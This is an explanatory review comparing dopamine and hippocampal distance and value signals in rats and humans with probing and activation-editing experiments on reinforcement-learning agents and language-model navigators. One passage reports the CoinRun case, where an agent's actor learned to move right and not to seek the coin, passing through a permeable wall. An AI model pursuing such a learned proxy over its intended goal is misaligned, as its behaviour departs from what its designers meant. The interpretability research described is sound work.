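In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) changed both the routes and the rewards in one maze. Ten rats ran between three reward ports at the corners of a triangle, with barriers in between. In most sessions, the ports rewarded 90%, 50% or 10% of visits. After every 50 to 70 runs, the researchers either changed these probabilities or moved a barrier.

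The rats preferred ports that were closer and more likely to give a reward. In nine of the ten rats, dopamine ramped up on the way to a port. The ramp was larger for ports with a higher probability of reward, and it was larger along the whole route if the port had given a reward on the last visit. A model that discounted each port's expected reward by path distance matched the signal closely and explained much more of it than running speed did.

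The dopamine signal changed in two ways as the rats learned. After a single reward in a series of failures, a bump in dopamine appeared near the port and moved further back along the route on later runs. Cached values should spread in this way, since each place's value is updated from the value of the next place. But a reward also raised dopamine on a different route to the same port, including in places the rat had not just passed through. That requires some knowledge of how the routes connect. A model with both processes fitted better than one with either process alone.

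A large pulse of dopamine also occurred when a rat found an opening where a barrier had been. A newly blocked path produced a much smaller pulse or none. Finding the opening resembles a jump on the virtual track, because a shorter route suddenly raises the value, but the pulse could also reflect the chance to explore. Krausz and colleagues think the pulse is some form of error signal but don't know which.

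The researchers interpret the ramps as value, which they consider the simplest explanation, but acknowledge that they did not design the study to test prediction-error accounts. In the forgetting model, the prediction error is proportional to value along the route, so ramps that closely match value could reflect either one.

The study is stronger evidence against pure distance, because the ramps changed with the odds even when the barriers did not move. However, the odds and the barriers changed in separate sessions, so the study did not test whether a better reward could offset a longer route.

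### What newer dopamine studies change

Dopamine may not ramp at all if rewards are too far apart in time. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) describes mice that ran down a virtual hallway for sucrose, with either short or long intervals between runs. The mice reached similar speeds before the reward in both conditions, but their dopamine ramped only when the intervals were short. A signal that depended only on the distance to the reward, or on the discounted value of the next reward, should have ramped in both. Any explanation therefore has to include the time between rewards, and a missing ramp doesn't show that an animal isn't expecting a reward.

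Sensor location could also affect the results. There is evidence that dopamine tracks discounted value in the inner part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the lower striatum, and tracks how fast that value changes in the outer part. If so, the value account would be correct for the inner part and the prediction-error account for the outer part.

Theorists are still trying to explain these findings together. *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function* (2026) argues that learning in continuous time can account for bursts, slow background changes and ramps in dopamine.

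### Distance signals in the human brain

A contrasting case comes from the *hippocampus* and the neighbouring *entorhinal cortex*, which contain many of the brain's known cells for location. In *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances* (Howard, Javadi and colleagues, 2014), people learned the layout of London's Soho district from maps and a walking tour. The next day, in a brain scanner, they watched films of routes through the area and had to indicate the shortest way to a goal. The goal changed several times per route, and the film sometimes took a forced detour.

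Between junctions, activity in the back of the hippocampus rose with path distance, while activity in the front rose with straight-line distance. When a new goal appeared, the entorhinal response grew with the change in straight-line distance but not with the change in path distance. At detours, the response in the back of the right hippocampus grew with the length the detour added.

Howard and colleagues did not vary how much any goal was worth, so they didn't control for value directly. But the entorhinal result is hard to explain as value, because value depends on the route a person has to take. The response also didn't differ between nearer and farther new goals, which should change value in opposite directions.

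The hippocampal path signal is more ambiguous. Activity that rises with path distance could be a value signal with its sign reversed, or it could reflect how much of the route is left to plan. A longer detour also causes a larger drop in value, so the response to detours could be a prediction error.

As a control, the participants also watched films without navigating and pressed the buttons they were told to press. In this condition, the link between distance and hippocampal activity during travel between junctions disappeared. The images alone therefore can't explain the link, but value still could, because people who aren't trying to reach a goal have no reason to value getting closer to it.

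*Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* (2019) later revised parts of this account. It compared a recently learned university campus with a familiar one. The back of the right hippocampus tracked distance on the new campus, but on the familiar campus it tracked distance only when the route ahead had many turns. The retrosplenial cortex tracked distance on the familiar campus. At decision points on the new campus, the middle of the hippocampus was more active when the goal was farther away and less directly ahead. In Soho, the back of the hippocampus had shown the opposite pattern.

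Ottink, de Haas and Doeller (2025), in *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps*, moved roadblocks in a virtual city, which changed the path distances between eight objects but not the straight-line distances. They then scanned people looking at pictures of the objects and compared the brain activity each picture produced. The similarity between two objects' activity patterns changed with the path distance between them, but only in people who tended to navigate by learned routes rather than by a mental map. The participants weren't travelling to any of the objects during these scans, so progress towards a reward is an unlikely explanation. Their brains seem to have stored relations between places, which is closer to the map interpretation than to an error term.

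### Which designs transfer to artificial agents

The main advantage of an artificial agent over an animal is that an experimenter can record the critic's output, V, at every step, calculate the prediction error from it, and compare both with the decoded signal. Kim and colleagues had to infer the value curve from the responses to jumps, and Krausz and colleagues estimated values by fitting learning models.

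Sudden jumps transfer well to trained agents as a way to distinguish signals that track a level from signals that track its rate of change. In a standard actor-critic agent, the training program calculates the prediction error outside the network, from successive outputs of the critic. A network without memory can't compare two moments, so it can't produce a spike that depends on the size of the jump. To separate distance from value, the experimenter still has to change the reward, as in the S-shaped maze.

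Pauses are useful only for agents with memory. A network without memory responds to a frozen image the same way each time, so all its signals stay constant.

Experiments that change an agent's speed need care, because rewards are usually discounted by the number of steps. If each action moves the agent two squares instead of one, a goal 20 squares away takes ten steps to reach, and at γ = 0.9 the accurate value rises from 0.122 to 0.349. A critic with frozen weights and no information about the new speed would keep its old estimate.

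Krausz and colleagues' test of untaken routes is easier to run on an agent than on an animal, because the experimenter can place the agent on the other route and read V there immediately. But a reward on one route can change V on the other only if the agent is still learning or has a memory of recent rewards.

The ramping prediction error may not transfer to artificial agents. An artificial network's weights don't normally fade between episodes, so the average error should approach zero as the critic learns. The interval between runs also has no effect if each episode ends at the goal, because V then includes nothing after that point. The interval could matter in mazes like those of Mirowski and colleagues, where the agent returns to the goal repeatedly.

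Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a test closely equivalent to the control films, changing their robot's instruction but not the images. An experimenter could also remove the goal information.

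## Editing the signal to see what it drives

The tests so far change the maze, the reward or the training and check what happens to the decoded distance. In an artificial network, an experimenter can also change the signal itself and record what the agent does. This is the most direct way to test whether the agent's actions depend on the signal.

### Shifting the distance by a known number of steps

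A linear probe estimates distance as w · h + b, where h is the activity of the units in one layer, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant. The smallest change in activity that raises the estimate by k steps is

Δh = k·w/‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a layer has two units, with probe weights 3 and 4. To add five steps, the experimenter adds 0.6 to the first unit's activity and 0.8 to the second's, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

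The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Fit the probe on a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, and test it on new mazes.
2. Freeze the network's weights, pause the agent in a recorded state, and add Δh to the layer's activity.
3. Let the later layers finish their computation, then record the critic's output and the action probabilities separately.
4. Repeat this in many states, with shifts of several sizes in both directions.

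The recordings have to be made before the agent moves, because a different move would take it to a different square, where V would differ anyway. The choice of layer also matters, because if the actor and critic are separate networks, an edit to the actor's network can't reach the critic, and V would stay the same whatever the signal represents.

The value formulas predict how much an edit should change the critic's output. If the critic relies entirely on this signal, lowering the decoded distance from 10 to 5 should raise V from 0.349 to 0.590 at γ = 0.9 and R = 1. A smaller rise would suggest that the critic also uses other information.

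The direction that best predicts distance may not be the direction in which activity changes with distance. Suppose unit A's activity is distance plus image brightness, and unit B's is brightness alone. The probe subtracts B from A to get distance. In real states, five extra steps raise A by 5 and leave B unchanged, but the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 5 raises A by 2.5 and lowers B by 2.5. An actor that reads only A would receive half the intended shift, and anything that reads B would respond as if the image had become darker. The experimenter can avoid this by using the average difference in activity between real states at different distances as the direction for the edit.

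### Random directions and swapped activity

Any large enough change to a network's activity can disrupt its behaviour, so the experimenter also needs to test edits of the same size in random directions. In a layer of 256 units, a random edit the same size as one that shifts the decoded distance by five steps typically changes that distance by only about 0.3 steps. If the random edit alters the agent's actions as much as the distance edit does, the effect has little to do with distance.

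Random directions can be too weak a control, however, because a network may use only a small part of the available space. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a network trained to continue random taxi routes through Manhattan. It found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and 244 of the layer's 1,600 dimensions held 90% of the variance among these directions. A random direction would have, on average, only 15% of its squared length in those 244 dimensions. A stricter control would choose random directions from the dimensions in which the activity varies most.

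Swapping activity between real states partly avoids artificial values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method, *activation patching*, as substituting part of the activity at an intermediate layer. The experimenter could record the agent's activity 11 steps from the goal and use its component along the distance direction to replace the same component when the agent is five steps away.

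Swaps need controls as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires the real swap in a language model to have a larger effect than two control swaps. One control swaps in activity from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words, and the other swaps the same number of randomly chosen components. A useful equivalent for distance is to swap activity between two states that are equally far from their goals in different mazes, which should change very little.

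A more revealing test uses the cued-reward task and swaps the component between two states of equal value. In one, a one-point goal is five steps away, and in the other, a 1.88-point goal is eleven steps away. If the component encodes V, the swap should change nothing. If it encodes distance, and the critic computes value from that distance, the state with the one-point goal receives a distance of 11 and its V should fall from 0.59 to 0.314. The experimenter has to leave the rest of the layer unchanged, because it may also encode the reward cue and the map.

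### Four possible outcomes

| Critic's output | Action probabilities | Most natural interpretation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stay the same | The signal serves the critic | The action being tested doesn't depend on distance |
| Stays the same | Change | The actor uses the signal, as the error reading requires | The edit also altered a direction or another cue |
| Changes | Change | Both use it, or the actor steers by value | The edit disrupted the whole network |
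| Stays the same | Stay the same | The probe computes distance from a map, or the network ignores the signal | The edit missed the direction that the network uses, or another copy of the signal remains |

If both outputs change, the signal could still be an error term, because a critic can calculate value from the error, as in the one-number controller. If the value-matched swap changes the agent's actions, the actor must be using something in that component other than V.

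An edit could plausibly change V without changing the action, because an actor and its critic can respond to different features of the environment. Langosco and colleagues found this in the video game CoinRun, where the agent had always trained with a coin beside the wall at the right end of the level. The critic's output was highest near that wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the coin's presence had no discernible effect on the output.

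They then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept moving right. The critic apparently assigned high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The experiment doesn't show what editing the network's activity would do, because it changed the game instead, and the agent had never been beyond the wall in training.

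### Actions that should depend on distance

An unchanged heading after an edit is weak evidence against an error term, because the best direction often doesn't depend on how far away the goal is. For example, in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), part of the critic encodes the agent's current position and its target as two vectors. The actor receives the direction and length of the target vector minus the position vector. This difference is an error term by construction, but the critic learns the space in which it is measured. The error-signal and value-estimate readings can therefore both be correct when designers connect the critic's representation to the actor.

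The next experiment changed only the direction input. In a U-shaped maze, three trained agents reached the goal in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and 0.2% with the reversed one. This shows that the actors used direction, but it doesn't show whether they used distance, because the distance input stayed the same.

In another test, Swaminathan and colleagues replaced the goal with the midpoint of a shortest route to it, which brought the target much closer but usually kept it in a similar direction. The new and original actions had an average cosine similarity of 0.789, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a target at a matched distance but off the route, the similarity was −0.072. The agent largely kept its heading when the distance changed, even though distance was one of its inputs. However, cosine similarity ignores how hard the agent pushes, and distance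 might have affected that.

The agent's decision to stop is a better test. In the task described in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), the agent moves 0.25 m at a time and succeeds only if it chooses to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. If an error term controls that choice, setting the decoded distance to zero should make the agent stop wherever it is, and adding a metre when it arrives should make it walk past the goal. Changing the distance from 30 m to 25 m should have almost no effect. An edit that only disrupted the agent's behaviour in general would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

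The decision to stop may have its own signal, however. The taxi network of Beckmann and colleagues has no critic and uses an "at-goal" feature to decide when to stop. A separate "goal compass" encodes the direction of the destination and makes moves towards it more likely. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. Editing a graded distance signal in such a network might affect neither heading nor stopping, so the experimenter should also look for a signal that marks arrival.

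*Braking* tests whether the agent compares distance with speed. If it does, lowering the decoded distance from five metres to one should make the vehicle in the earlier example brake at 2 m/s, because it needs two metres to stop. The same edit should not make it brake at 1 m/s, because it then needs only half a metre.

With two goals, an experimenter can try to change which one the agent chooses. In the earlier example with a penalty of one point per step, the ten-point goal was worth one point less than the nearer six-point goal. Shortening the decoded distance to the ten-point goal by two steps should therefore make the agent switch. This can work only if the network has a separate signal for each goal. A switch would be consistent with either a value estimate or an error signal.

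Deleting a signal is simpler than shifting it, but the result is less specific. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) reports that some units in a trained navigation agent predicted the distance to its target. Six of these were also among the best predictors of the distance from the starting point, and removing just those six drastically reduced performance. The agent evidently needed something in those units, but they could also have carried direction, position or value. Shifting the signal by a few steps would give stronger evidence about distance if the only effect was that the agent stopped earlier or later.

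### Language models that choose the longer route

The most detailed intervention study on distance so far is by Luo and colleagues, who edited the activity of language models as they navigated grids and shopped online. The models were Qwen2.5, at about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B.

In the navigation task, each model had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. At each step, the prompt described the four neighbouring squares and listed everything the model had observed so far. The three models reached the goal in 13%, 58% and 55% of the 1,400 mazes, and often moved back and forth between the same squares.

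A linear probe read each model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted the remaining path distance after each of the four possible moves. The researchers then compared the move that the probe ranked best with the one that the model preferred:

| Model | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.3% | At most 1.8% |
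| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 34.2% | At most 1.8% |

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on correct distances from 1,200 mazes, while the models received only instructions. Still, the activity contained the information needed to choose a better move, but the models often failed to act on it.

Another probe predicted the path distance to the goal from every square on the grid. Luo and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts the rows and columns between a square and the goal and ignores obstacles. On squares where a known obstacle forced a detour, the probe's errors were much smaller than the rule's, so the network's activity reflected the obstacles as well as the positions. A single estimate of the current state's value could not supply all these distances, so the network must have contained something closer to a map, or a value for every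 square.

### Edits from probes and edits from real differences

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the decoded distances. For each decision, they took the move the probe ranked best and the move the model had originally chosen. One unit of their edit lowered the decoded distance after the probe's move by half a step and raised the distance after the model's move by the same amount. This is a better test than shifting the distance from the current square, because it changes the comparison between moves. They measured how much the edit shifted the model's odds towards the probe's move.

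The smallest edit that produced this change in the probe's output had little effect at any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked at some layers, but the pattern was inconsistent. The models may not have used the decoded distances, or the probe's direction may have differed from the one the later layers used, as in the two-unit example.

The researchers therefore derived another edit, which they call *Natural Value Transport*, from natural differences in activity. They gave the model pairs of prompts that were identical except for one square, which was marked free in one prompt and blocked in the other. They kept the pairs in which this changed the remaining distance for at least one other possible move. They then used regression to estimate how the activity changed for a given change in the decoded distances.

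These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. As controls, Luo and colleagues fitted the regression to shuffled pairings of distance changes and activity changes, and also tried random directions. They scaled both controls to the size of the real edit, and neither consistently reproduced its effect.

They also applied the edits throughout whole runs, using the probe to choose the preferred move at each step. Each grid result comes from 100 new mazes:

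| Model | Grid success before and after | Runs with back-and-forth loops | Average shopping reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The smallest model improved most on the grid. The larger models solved only six and nine more mazes out of 100, so chance could account for much of their improvement. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the highest-scoring legal move. If they did not do the same in the unedited runs, this could have contributed to the gains.

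The edits were also unnaturally strong. The remaining distances after two possible moves can differ by at most two steps, because the agent can always return through its current square. The edits were meant to change that difference by 12.5 steps for both Qwen models and by four steps for GPT-OSS-20B. They show that changes in this direction can drive the models' choices, but they don't show that differences of normal size do.

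Marking a square as blocked changes the model's map as well as the distance, and may change its representation of which moves are legal, so some of that information could have entered the edit. The researchers' other probe decoded the map with 96% to 98% accuracy per square in the two larger models. Running it after an edit would show whether the edit had created a false obstacle.

### What the grid and shopping tasks each measure

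Luo and colleagues call the decoded quantity "value", but on the grid they define it as the negative of the remaining path distance. The grid experiment therefore can't distinguish a value estimate from an error term, although it does distinguish what the model represents from what it uses. The models also had no critic whose output the researchers could record, so the experiment tests only the action half of the four-outcome table.

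The shopping task partly avoids this problem. A model had to find and buy a product that matched a written request, and its reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how well the product matched. Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the final rewards. This estimate reflects the model's own policy and doesn't depend on path distance.

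A linear probe ranked about 80% of product pairs correctly. In 40% to 44% of cases, the probe identified the better product but the model preferred the worse one, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%. The gap between what a model represents and what it uses therefore also appears with expected reward. But the task has no distance signal to compare with value, so it can't show whether distance or value guides navigation.

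It is easier to predict how behaviour should change when editing a decoded plan than when editing a decoded distance to the goal, because a plan specifies which moves to make, while distance affects behaviour only through a comparison or a decision such as when to stop. Bush and colleagues edited the representation of planned moves in their Sokoban agent and could steer it to form and carry out the plans they wanted.

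### The same edit in separately trained agents

Agents with the same task and training can differ in whether they use a signal. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained networks to control small automata, machines that move between a few internal states as symbols arrive. The agent chose the symbol on about half the steps, and the symbol was random on the rest. The agent saw every symbol but not the machine's state, and earned a reward only if the machine finished in an accepted state.

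Because Allchin knew the true state at every step, he could calculate the best possible play and fit a probe for the state. He distinguishes a *perception gap*, in which the network doesn't encode the state well enough for the probe to recover it, from a *planning gap*, in which the probe can recover the state but the agent still plays poorly. In one task, the probe recovered the state well but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. The grid models of Luo and colleagues resemble agents with a planning gap.

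Allchin then moved the activity along the direction that encoded the state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that the machine's rules called for. He compared the results with random edits of the same size:

| Training | Predicted action after the real edit | Predicted action after a random edit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agents with an extra objective to predict the state | 32% to 68% of cases | 0% to 21% |
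| Five agents trained on reward alone in one task | 4% to 47% | 4% to 7% |

The random edits are a necessary baseline for these figures, because in some agents they produced the predicted action about a fifth of the time. Of the five agents trained on reward alone, three responded more often to the real edit than to the random one, and two showed no difference. The five differed only in their random training seed, so an experimenter who edited only one could have concluded either that such agents use the decoded state or that they ignore it. A test of a distance signal should likewise include several separately trained agents and report the result for each.
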